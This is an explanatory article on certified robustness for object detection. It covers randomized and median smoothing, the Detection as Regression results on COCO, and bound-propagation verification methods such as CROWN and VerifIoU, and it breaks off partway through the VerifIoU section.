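# Certified robustness for object detection, segmentation and tracking

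## What is a robustness certificate, and why is a detector harder to certify than a classifier?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a stated property of a model's output holds for every input in a stated perturbation set. For example, it might prove that a classifier's label stays "truck" for all images that differ from the original by less than some amount. Research on certified robustness has mostly sought such proofs for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Many safety-critical vision systems depend instead on object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, segmentation models, which outline them, and trackers, which follow them from frame to frame.

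Researchers want proofs of robustness because of adversarial examples. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input that is within a small distance of an ordinary input but gets a different answer from the model. Its examples are a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after invisible noise is added, and a stop sign with a few stickers on it that a person can still read easily but a neural network may misread.

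If a developer retrains a model on successful attacks until every known attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that other attacks may still succeed, and that stronger attacks later broke many of the defences that relied on such evidence. A certificate does not cover inputs outside the set, but it covers every input inside it, including those that no published attack would find, so a later attack cannot overturn it.

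An input without a certificate may still be safe. Exact methods can determine whether an attack exists, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Methods for larger models are conservative, meaning they sometimes fail to certify a safe input. The usual score is therefore certified accuracy at a given radius, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the proof holds out to that radius.

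### What the models output, and how to score it

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label, and the length of the list depends on the image. *VerifIoU* (2024) represents the raw output of a detector for a single kind of object as k candidates of five numbers each. Four are the coordinates of two opposite corners of the box, and the fifth is an objectness score, which is the model's confidence that the box contains an object. Candidates with low scores are normally left out of the final output. YOLO-v3, a widely used detector, produces 10,647 candidates per image, according to *Daedalus* (2019). A segmentation model assigns a label to each pixel, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels yields a million labels. A tracker takes a video and returns boxes with identities, so that vehicle 7 in one frame is still vehicle 7 in the next.

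*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) lists driving, railways, aeronautics, healthcare and robotics among the fields that use object detection. Similarly, in military surveillance and targeting, an operator wants to know where the vehicle is and where it is heading, which a single label for the whole frame does not show.

Scoring a box is more complicated than scoring a label. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the true and predicted boxes are both 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is also 20 pixels too low, the IoU falls to 0.47, just below the 0.5 threshold that many benchmarks use to count a detection as correct.

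A detector usually proposes several boxes for the same object, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. If two boxes on one truck score 0.90 and 0.85 and have an IoU of 0.8, NMS keeps the first.

Average precision (AP) measures a detector's accuracy over a whole test set. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as boxes are added in order of decreasing confidence. Suppose the test set contains two trucks and the detector outputs three boxes. In order of confidence, the boxes are correct, wrong and correct. The first box finds half of the trucks at a precision of 1, and the third finds the other half at a precision of 2/3, so AP is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or about 0.83. mAP@50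 is the mean AP over all classes when a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object's box to count as correct.

Most certificates measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker changes three values by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the l2 norm of the change is 0.3 and the l-infinity norm is 0.2.

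Cohen and colleagues calculate that an l2 budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 grey levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A small change to every pixel can exceed that budget. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, and brightening each by one level out of 255 produces a change with an l2 norm of about 1.5. A certificate at l2 radius 0.5, the radius most commonly reported for classifiers, would not cover that change.

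### Randomized smoothing for a classifier

Randomized smoothing was the first method to produce certificates for full-size photographs. It leaves the original network (the base model) unchanged and wraps a voting procedure around it. The result is a new classifier, called the smoothed model. Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Choose a noise level σ and make many copies of the image, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
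2. Run the base model on 100 copies and note the most frequent label. This is the candidate answer.
3. Run the base model on a fresh batch, 100,000 copies in their experiments, and count how often the candidate comes up. From the count compute p, a lower bound on the true probability of that label under noise. A standard confidence interval for proportions supplies the bound, with a 0.1% chance of being too high.
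4. If p exceeds one half, return the label with the certified radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain, that is, give no answer.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function (CDF), so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. The smoothed model then gives the same label to every image within an l2 distance of 0.32 of the original.

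Votes under random noise can limit an adversary's effect because a perturbation added to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so only some of the votes can change. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all base models that give the label with probability p on the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes to a shift of length d has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. Even that model still gives the label a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the votes. In the example above, a perturbation of length 0.2 leaves the label with at least 68% of the vote. The worst-case share falls to one half at d = R. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

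The argument uses no fact about the base model except p. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property, and it is why researchers thought of applying smoothing to detectors. However, the noise is much larger than the perturbations it certifies against. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical l2 length of about 97, roughly 300 times the certified radius of 0.32.

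On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at l2 radius 0.5 with a model whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius 3.0, their best certified accuracy was 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the object harder for the base model to recognize.

Results have improved a good deal since 2019. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report 74% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with 79% ordinary accuracy. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to clean up each noisy copy before classification, and trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a single base model. They certified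 only 100 ImageNet images, so the sampling error is around nine points either way. Their six-point lead over the best earlier variant is therefore weak evidence, but the 25-point gain since 2019 is too large to be due to chance. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports 64.4% at the same radius for a diffusion-based version without retraining.

The number of copies, n, also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies get the same label, they only support the claim that p is at least α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* lists results that show this effect on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy falls from 35.3% at radius 0.75 to exactly zero at radius 1.0.

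This voting is slow. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. With a diffusion model in front, certifying one image takes about 25.6 minutes, according to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). Prediction alone is much faster because 100 copies may be enough. On 2019 hardware it took 0.15 seconds per image, with the smoothed model abstaining on 12% of images. That is still longer than the 0.04 seconds between images from a camera running at 25 frames per second.

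### Three kinds of guarantee

Smoothing gives a guarantee for the smoothed model that holds, with high confidence, against every perturbation in the set. The literature uses similar names for two other kinds of statement, and a buyer who confuses either with this guarantee will think they have a stronger one than they do.

A deterministic certificate applies to the base model itself and involves no sampling, so an unlucky sample can't make it wrong. One way to get such a certificate is to build a network whose output cannot change much faster than its input. If a classifier decides by the sign of a score f(x), and the score changes at most K times as fast as the image, then no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can flip the decision. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at l2 radius 1, with an ordinary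 accuracy of 41.0%. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 64% at that radius with smoothing. Another deterministic method, bound propagation, computes guaranteed limits on the values in each layer of an existing network.

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing's 0.1% error rate makes it unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The penalty seems smaller than they suggest. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies agree and σ is 0.25, tightening the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius from about 0.31 to 0.30. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to this rate. A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only the smoothed model, so an operator who certifies with the vote but deploys the bare network for speed has no guarantee. Even if the operator deploys the smoothed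 model, an attacker near the edge of the certified radius can push the vote close to a tie and force the system to abstain.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee leaves the base model unchanged and covers only random perturbations. A tester draws perturbations from some distribution and counts how many change the output. If none of 1,000 draws does, the tester can claim with 99.9% confidence that fewer than 0.7% of all such draws would. This is useful for sensor noise or rain on the lens, provided that the draws resemble them. It offers little against an adversary, who will search for the perturbations that do change the output. Smoothing samples in much the same way, but it uses the base model's tolerance of noise to construct another model, and the theorem about worst-case perturbations applies to that new model.

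### What changes when the output is a list of boxes

Smoothing assumes that every noisy copy yields one label from the same list. A detector run on two noisy copies of a street scene may return three boxes for the first and four for the second, in a different order. Counting votes therefore requires first matching the boxes in one list to those in the other, and the noise affects this matching as well as the boxes themselves.

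Box coordinates cause a separate problem because ten thousand noisy copies of an image can give ten thousand slightly different positions for the left edge of a truck, with no majority among them. A certificate for a box therefore gives a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Median smoothing, for example, obtains these limits from percentiles instead of votes. How useful the limits are depends on how much of the object the box still covers. *Detection as Regression* (2020) measures this by the worst-case IoU, the lowest overlap with the true box that any box within the limits can have, and calls a box certifiably correct if that value exceeds a threshold.

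The rule is harder to satisfy for small objects. Suppose the predicted box is perfect and the certificate allows each edge to move by up to 10 pixels. For an object of 100 by 100 pixels, the worst case is a box of 80 by 80, with an IoU of 0.64, which passes at a threshold of 0.5. For an object of 40 by 40 pixels, the worst case is a box of 20 by 20, with an IoU of 0.25, which fails. A pixel bound that is tight enough for a nearby vehicle can therefore be too loose for a distant one, which appears smaller in the image.

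NMS makes the outputs depend on each other because it compares candidates' scores to decide which boxes to keep. If two overlapping candidates score 0.81 and 0.80, a tiny change to the image can swap their order and make the reported box jump. A proof about one candidate may therefore not hold after NMS. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) describes a network that guarantees a particular enlarged box contains the whole object, but NMS can delete that box if a neighbour with a large overlap has an equal or higher score. The paper replaces NMS with non-max-inclusion, a rule which guarantees that at least one box in the final list contains the object. Certifying a standard detector without modifying it requires either carrying the proof through NMS or applying it to the final list.

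A detector also has more ways to be wrong. It can miss an object, put the box in the wrong place, report an object that does not exist, or, like a classifier, assign the wrong label. Attackers target these failures separately, and Lébé and colleagues test their detector with attacks that remove boxes, fabricate them, change their labels or shift their position. Protection against one failure can be worthless against another. A detector that filled the frame with boxes of every size would never miss a vehicle, but it would be useless. A certificate for a detector therefore has to specify which failure it excludes, and the right choice depends on the application. An obstacle-avoidance system can tolerate some phantom obstacles, whereas for a weapon sight a false target may be the worst outcome.

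In 2026, Lébé and colleagues described certified defences for object detection as still at an early stage, and their own work suggests why. They built the slope-limited layers that give classifiers deterministic certificates into SSD, an established one-pass detector. They kept the limit in the layers that classify each candidate box but not in those that compute coordinates, because it is still unclear how well such networks can handle regression. They also left NMS unchanged. After the same adversarial training, their detector scored up to 15 mAP@50 points higher than ordinary SSD on Pascal VOC, a standard detection benchmark, under attacks that neither had met in training. This improvement was measured against particular attacks and is not certified.

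## How does adding random noise certify a bounding box?

Randomized smoothing can certify a box coordinate by taking the median of the detector's predictions on noisy copies of the image instead of counting votes. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues at the University of Maryland named this median smoothing and used it in *Detection as Regression* to build what was, to their knowledge, the first certified defence for object detectors. Their method treats the whole process from image to final list of boxes as one function, so it works with an existing detector and needs no separate proof for NMS. However, it runs the detector 2,000 times per image, and in their main experiments it certified fewer than one in six objects.

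### Why not average the coordinates?

The simplest way to smooth a number is to average it: run the detector on many noisy copies and report, say, the mean position of a box's left edge. A certificate for this mean exists, but it uses only the mean itself and the range of values that the coordinate can take. If the range runs from l to u and the mean is g, then after a perturbation of l2 length d the new mean is at least

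l + (u − l) × Φ(Φ⁻¹((g − l)/(u − l)) − d/σ)

and at most the same expression with a plus sign before d/σ. Here σ is the noise level and Φ is the normal CDF, as in the classifier's certificate.

Chiang and colleagues set σ to 0.25 and certified against perturbations of length up to 0.36, so d/σ is at most 1.44. Suppose the image is 640 pixels wide and the left edge has a mean position of 320. With d/σ at 1.44, the formula guarantees only that the mean stays between pixels 48 and 592. The limits are this wide even if every noisy copy puts the edge at exactly 320, because the formula must also cover a detector that outputs 0 on half of the copies and 640 on the other half, which has the same mean.

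The limits are narrower near the sides of the image, where a mean of 32 gives limits of about 1 and 268. Chiang and colleagues point out that this bias would make the system more vulnerable to attacks on the middle of the range.

Much of the looseness comes from ignoring the spread of the answers. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give the example of a classifier that assigns a confidence score of 0.55 to every noisy copy. No perturbation can change that average, yet a bound computed from the average alone certifies only a very small radius. By using the whole distribution of scores, they certified larger radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses both the mean and variance of the answers for models that output a single number.

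Even when the whole distribution is known, a few extreme predictions can shift the mean a lot. Suppose 97.5% of the noisy copies put the box's left edge at pixel 315 or further right, and the other 2.5% put it anywhere. Under Kumar and colleagues' theorem, a perturbation of length 0.36 could lower the mean to about 220. The median could not fall below 315, because at most 30% of the copies could end up below that point.

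### How percentiles limit the median

Write h_p(x) for the p-th percentile of a coordinate over noisy copies of image x, that is, the value that a share p of the copies fall at or below. The smoothed detector reports the median, h_0.5(x). Chiang and colleagues proved that for every perturbation δ shorter than ε,

h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), with a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, so a is Φ(−ε/σ) and b is Φ(ε/σ). With ε/σ = 1.44, these are about 7.5% and 92.5%. The certified range for a truck's left edge therefore runs from the 7.5th to the 92.5th percentile of its positions on the noisy copies. No perturbation within the radius can move the median outside this range.

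The proof turns the coordinate into a yes-or-no question. Let T be the 92.5th percentile of the left edge's position across noisy copies of the original image. The question is whether the edge in a given copy is at T or further left, and the answer is yes for 92.5% of the copies. This is a classifier with two labels, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies. After a perturbation of length 0.36, the answer is still yes for at least Φ(1.44 − 1.44), or one half, of the noisy copies, so the median edge position cannot lie to the right of T. The same argument in the other direction gives the lower limit.

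This bound does not depend on the range of the coordinate. If the central 85% of the answers are close together, the limits are narrow, no matter how extreme the rest are.

### Turning a list of boxes into a fixed set of numbers

The theorem applies to functions that always return the same quantities in the same order, which a detector does not do. Chiang and colleagues therefore convert the detector's output as follows.

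1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to each.
2. Clean each copy with a denoiser, a separate network trained to remove noise of that strength.
3. Run the detector on each cleaned copy, including its usual NMS step.
4. Put the resulting boxes into bins according to their label and the cell of a 3-by-3 grid in which their centre lies. Within each bin, order them by position.
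5. Pad every bin with infinite values until it has the same number of slots for every copy.
6. For each coordinate in each slot, sort the 2,000 values and read off the median and the two limits.

Bins prevent one missed object from disturbing all the boxes after it. Suppose one copy yields a car, a dog and a truck, in that order, and another misses the dog. In a single list, the truck would move from third place to second, so the second slot would mix dog positions with truck positions, and its percentiles could span half the picture. With a bin for each label, the missing dog has no effect on the truck. If the bins are based on location instead, an object whose centre lies close to a cell border can fall into one bin on some copies and the neighbouring bin on others, and then neither bin may contain it often enough for a certificate.

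Chiang and colleagues treat the label as a fifth coordinate and certify it only if its lower and upper limits are the same. They take the median separately for each coordinate, so the four edges of the reported box can come from four different copies, and the detector may never have produced that exact box.

Because of the padding, each copy on which the detector misses the object contributes an infinite value to the slot. The 92.5th percentile is therefore finite only if the detector finds the object in more than about 92.5% of the copies. The smoothed detector reports a box even when the object appears in only about half of them, so for many of the boxes it reports, the proof doesn't rule out disappearance under attack.

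Sampling makes the requirement stricter. The 92.5th percentile of 2,000 draws is only an estimate, so Chiang and colleagues use a value further up the sorted list, which lies beyond the true percentile with 99.999% confidence. Their binomial formula puts this at about the 1,900th of the 2,000 values, so the detector can miss the object in no more than about 5% of the copies. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that the gap between theoretical and sampled percentiles for median smoothing narrows as the number of samples grows. A finite limit at this confidence requires at least 148 copies, and with only 148 the detector would have to find the object in every one.

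### The worst box within the limits

A lower and an upper limit on each of four coordinates give 16 boxes whose edges all sit at a limit. Chiang and colleagues compute the IoU of each with the true box and keep the lowest. These 16 are enough because moving an edge away from its true position, in either direction, can only reduce the IoU, so the minimum is always at a limit. If the limits are so wide that the left edge could reach the right edge, or the top could reach the bottom, the worst-case IoU is zero.

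For a correctly placed square, the smallest possible box has the lowest IoU. If the square has side s and each edge may move by m pixels, that IoU is (1 − 2m/s)². With a side of 100 pixels and edges that may move by 10, it is 0.64, as in the earlier example. The largest possible box has an IoU of 0.69, and a box shifted diagonally has 0.68.

The worst-case IoU stays at 0.5 or more only if m is at most 14.6% of s. That is nearly 15 pixels for a 100-by-100 square but less than 3 for a 20-by-20 one. In practice, m must be smaller still, because the median box is rarely perfect and its error also lowers the IoU.

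The calculation also requires the true box, which is available only for a labelled test set. In deployment, an operator could use the coordinate limits to tell how far an attack might move the predicted box, but not whether the original prediction was correct.

Chiang and colleagues compute three scores over a test set. Certified recall is the number of detections whose worst-case IoU exceeds the threshold (0.5 in their experiments), divided by the number of real objects. Certified precision divides the same count by the largest number of boxes the detector could output under any perturbation in the set, which they find by counting every slot they cannot prove to be empty. A false box that appears in 10% of the noisy copies therefore lowers certified precision, even though the smoothed detector never reports it on the clean image. Certified AP is the area under the curve of certified precision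 against certified recall. They evaluate the curve at only five objectness thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.8, and add up the area in steps, which slightly underestimates it.

### Results on COCO

Chiang and colleagues ran their experiments on 5,000 test images from MS-COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday scenes. They smoothed YOLOv3 and two detectors that propose regions and then classify them, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. All AP figures are at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

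| Base detector | AP before smoothing | AP after smoothing | Certified AP at radius 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Smoothing lowers YOLOv3's AP by about a third even without an attack, and the guarantee covers only a small part of the remaining AP. The researchers were surprised that the more accurate base detectors did worse. A detector does better under certification when it gives the same answer on every noisy copy, and clean accuracy evidently doesn't predict this well.

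The certified AP of 4.2% reflects both lost correct boxes and extra false ones. At an objectness threshold of 0.8, the smoothed YOLOv3 outputs about 227 boxes for every 1,000 real objects in clean images, and 209 of them are correct. At least 114 correct boxes remain under any perturbation in the set, so more than half of the correct detections are certified. Precision falls more, from 92% on clean images to a certified 30%, largely because the proof can't rule out that the total number of boxes could rise to 385.

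Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises certified recall only from 11.4% to 14.7%, while the possible number of boxes grows to about 1,450 per 1,000 objects. The best certified recall in any configuration was 16.0%, which is still very low. Certified recall is more useful than certified AP for a user whose main worry is a missed vehicle.

The denoiser made the largest difference. Without it, AP after smoothing fell from 32.0% to 9.5% and certified AP from 4.2% to 0.4%, because YOLOv3 had not been trained on noisy images. The bins also mattered, as AP was 17.6% and certified AP was 1.2% with the denoiser but no bins, and with boxes ordered by objectness.

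Chiang and colleagues also varied the radius, using the threshold of 0.8 and only the first 500 test images. The percentiles in this table follow from their theorem.

| Radius | Percentiles that limit the median | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5 and 65.5 | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 15.9 and 84.1 | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 and 97.7 | 15.8% | 6.8% |

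Precision again falls much faster than recall. The subset seems to be harder than average, since the same settings gave a certified recall of 11.4% on all 5,000 images. So the trend is more informative than the exact values. A conference reviewer of *Detection as Regression* objected that the submitted version used 500 images throughout, and that the differences between sorting methods were therefore smaller than the sampling error. The paper was accepted on the assumption that the final version would use the full test set, and its main results do.

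All these radii are small for images of this size. Brightening a 640 by 480 pixel colour image by one grey level is a change of about 3.8, ten times the radius in the main experiments. Using 2,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.25 cannot certify any object beyond a radius of about 0.63, even if the detector finds it on every copy.

At 2,000 passes per image, a detector that normally takes 10 milliseconds would need 20 seconds, not counting the denoiser, which is far too slow for live video. An operator could estimate the median from fewer copies in the field, as is usual with smoothed classifiers, but the system would then have looser coordinate limits, or none, for the images it processes there.

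### Does the 99.999% cover the whole image?

Chiang and colleagues state a confidence of 99.999% for each coordinate, but their formula applies it separately to the lower and upper limits, so it does not cover both jointly. A box with four coordinates and a label has ten limits, each with a 0.001% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as the sum, 0.01%, so the confidence for the whole box is 99.99%. For an image with 20 boxes, it is 99.8%.

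This hardly affects the published scores. If each of the 5,000 test images contained seven boxes, there would be 350,000 limits, and on average no more than three or four would be wrong. The gap matters more for a system that processes images all day, but it is easy to close. For the limits on 20 boxes to all hold with 99.999% confidence, each limit would need an error rate of one in 20 million. With 2,000 copies, that stricter rate would move the upper limit from about the 1,900th value in the sorted list to about the 1,909th. The detector would then have to find an object on 95.5% of the copies instead of 95%.

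In either case the confidence concerns only the luck of the noise draws. It is not the probability that the box is correct.

### Is the bound loose, or was the attack weak?

Chiang and colleagues attacked their best smoothed detector to see how close the certified bound is to the detector's true robustness. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), targets the stage of a detector that assigns labels. It reduced recall by only 1.1%, far less than the certificate allows for, so they concluded that the bound is probably quite loose.

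A weak attack would have produced the same result, and this one seems to have been weak. It took 20 steps and estimated the direction of each from five noisy copies, which only roughly approximate a median over 2,000. It also targeted labels and did not directly try to move edges, although a moved edge is enough to make a box fail the certificate. Lébé and colleagues ran DAG for 100 steps against detectors without smoothing, where no sampling noise obscures the direction. One reviewer of *Detection as Regression* had asked for a powerful attack, ideally one designed for this defence. The paper also gives no result for the same attack on ordinary YOLOv3 at radius 0.36. If the attack barely affected that detector either, the 1.1% would not be evidence about smoothing.

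The proof's structure is better evidence that the bound is loose. Each limit allows for the perturbation that is worst for its coordinate, and the check of 16 boxes then assumes that a single perturbation can push all four edges to their worst positions at once. Certified precision also assumes that this perturbation fills every slot that could be filled, anywhere in the image. A single perturbation is unlikely to do all of this to a real detector.

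A later experiment allows a fairer comparison because its attacker can vary only one number, the angle of the car ahead. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied median smoothing to detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes from camera images, from the point clouds of a LiDAR (a laser range sensor), or from both. The attacker can rotate the car up to a given angle in a driving simulator. The researchers could search the whole range in steps of 0.01 degrees, which comes close to finding the true worst case.

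The smoothed version of CLOCs, a detector that combines both sensors, kept an IoU above 0.5 in 98.4% of 62 scenes when the search covered rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, but the certificate guaranteed this in only 53.2%. For FocalsConv, another combined detector, the search over 10 degrees either way found no failures, but the certificate guaranteed this IoU in none of the scenes. The certificates for detection confidence, which is a single number, were much tighter. CLOCs kept a confidence above 0.8 in 50% of the scenes under the 30-degree search, and the certificate guaranteed the same 50%.

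Certificates for boxes can thus be very loose even when the attack is strong. The comparison isn't exact, because Huang and colleagues bound the overlap of rotated three-dimensional boxes with an approximation that loosens the bound further. Confidence certificates were not always tight either. When the car ahead could be anywhere from 10 to 12 metres away, FocalsConv kept its confidence under search in 96.8% of the scenes, but the certificate guaranteed this in only 4.8%. Chiang and colleagues were probably right that their bound is loose, although the DAG result is weak evidence for this. Their detector's true worst-case recall lies between the certified and attacked values, and a user can rely only on the certified one.

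### Successors since 2020

Later work has extended median smoothing to new problems, but none of it appears to include a higher certified AP on COCO. In their 2026 review of certified detection, Lébé and colleagues cited only one smoothing method for detectors, *Detection as Regression*, and identified its 2,000 passes as the obstacle to using it where delay matters.

*COMMIT* is the most substantial extension to detection. A small rotation of a car changes many pixels by large amounts, so the l2 norm of the change is far larger than smoothing can certify directly. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the range of angles into intervals of 0.1 degrees and compute percentiles at the boundaries. Smoothing then only has to cover the small difference between any angle and the nearest boundary. They use separate noise levels for the camera image and the LiDAR points, and train the detectors on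 noisy data.

The certified results reach 100% in some settings, such as CLOCs at rotations of up to 10 degrees. They are not comparable with the 4.2% on COCO because the scenes are simulated, the camera images measure 64 by 87 pixels, and the certificate concerns a single vehicle, so boxes need no sorting or bins. The proof also assumes a certain smoothness in how the image changes within each interval, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment. The number of noisy samples rises to 600,000 per scene, which they argue is acceptable because certification takes place before deployment.

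*Center Smoothing* (2021) addresses the slack from bounding each coordinate separately. It treats the whole output as one point in a space with a distance measure, looks for a small ball that encloses most of the outputs on noisy copies of the image, and returns the ball's centre. The certificate limits how far a perturbation can move that centre. For object localisation, the distance can be based on IoU, so a single bound replaces the eight coordinate limits and the search for the worst corner. The bound compares the output under attack with the output on the clean image, so the true box must still be supplied separately.

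Better denoisers are perhaps the easiest way to improve on the COCO figures, given how much Chiang and colleagues gained from an early one. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) replaced purpose-built denoisers like theirs with publicly available diffusion models and significantly improved certified accuracy for classifiers. *Beyond Classification* (2025) has since evaluated the technique on other downstream tasks. The gain for a detector could be large, because cleaner copies make an object more likely to appear in the required 95% of them, but diffusion would add a slow step to each of the 2,000 passes.

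Most work on speeding up certification has focused on classifiers. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapts the number of samples to each image and certifies more than three times as fast, reducing the certified radius by at most 0.05. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times. It replaces much of the sampling with a formula for how noise affects the class probabilities, and box coordinates would need a different formula. Even if detectors gained the full tenfold speed-up, a smoothed detector would still need about 200 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

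Adding the noise later in the network could save more computation. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses median smoothing to certify image quality scores, but it adds noise to the features a network extracts from the image instead of to the image. Only the part of the model that turns features into a score has to run many times. A detector using this approach could do most of its work once per image. However, the theorem would cover changes to the features, so a guarantee about the image would also require a proven limit on how much a change in the pixels can change the features.

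## Can formal verification bound a detector's boxes?

Formal verification can put guaranteed limits on the boxes of an unmodified detector, without noise or sampling, but so far only for small images with a single object. A verifier takes a trained network and a set of perturbations, and calculates how far each output can move across that set. The deployed detector runs at its normal speed, but the proof covers only the images the tester checked.

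The guarantee is deterministic, with a small reservation about rounding error. The leading tools compute their bounds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the proofs hold only up to that error (LeCates and Wu, 2026, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*).

### How limits pass through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to obtain such limits. It replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit and carries these forward layer by layer.

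In a toy example, a network computes the left edge of a box from a single brightness value x, which an attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. The network has two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neuron A computes ReLU(x), neuron B computes ReLU(x + 1), and the left edge is at pixel 100 + 10 × (B − A).

Over the allowed range of x, A lies between 0 and 1, and B lies between 0 and 2. IBP therefore puts the edge between 100 + 10 × (0 − 1) = 90 and 100 + 10 × (2 − 0) = 120. The true range is only 100 to 110. As x rises from −1 to 0, A stays at zero while B grows, so the edge moves from 100 to 110. Above zero, A and B grow at the same rate and the edge stays at 110. Pixel 90 would require A = 1 and B = 0, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. IBP allows this combination because it keeps only the limits of each neuron and not their shared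 dependence on x. In a deep network, the overestimate builds up from layer to layer.

CROWN, a method that many verifiers use, avoids much of this by expressing the limits as formulas in the input. B equals x + 1 over the whole range, so CROWN can represent it exactly. A has a bend at zero, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line joins the end points and has the formula (x + 1)/2. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The limits on B − A follow by substitution:

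- With the upper line for A, B − A is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0.
- With a lower line of slope 1 for A, B − A is at most (x + 1) − x = 1.

The edge therefore lies between 100 and 110, and these limits are exact. With a slope of 0, the upper limit would have been 120, the same as for IBP. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest limits. According to LeCates and Wu, α-CROWN is the basis of the top two tools in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers.

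In a real network, the straight lines cannot follow thousands of bends, so CROWN's limits are loose too, though much less so than those of IBP. If they are too loose to settle the question, a verifier can split the problem into parts and compute limits for each. In the toy example, it could treat negative and positive values of x separately, and neither half would contain a bend. Given enough time, this method, called branch and bound, ends in either a proof or a counterexample, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

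### From coordinate limits to a worst-case IoU

Detection quality depends on the IoU with the true box, so limits on the four edges must be converted into limits on the IoU. Noémie Cohen, Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) showed how to do this in *Verification for Object Detection*. (She is not the Cohen of randomized smoothing.) The team, from the aircraft maker Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wanted to verify a detector that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. Their method became known as VerifIoU, the title of the 2025 conference version. The figures below are from the 2024 preprint.

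VerifIoU first runs an existing verifier, which returns an interval for each coordinate of the box. It then converts the four intervals into a range for the IoU. The paper compares two ways to do this.

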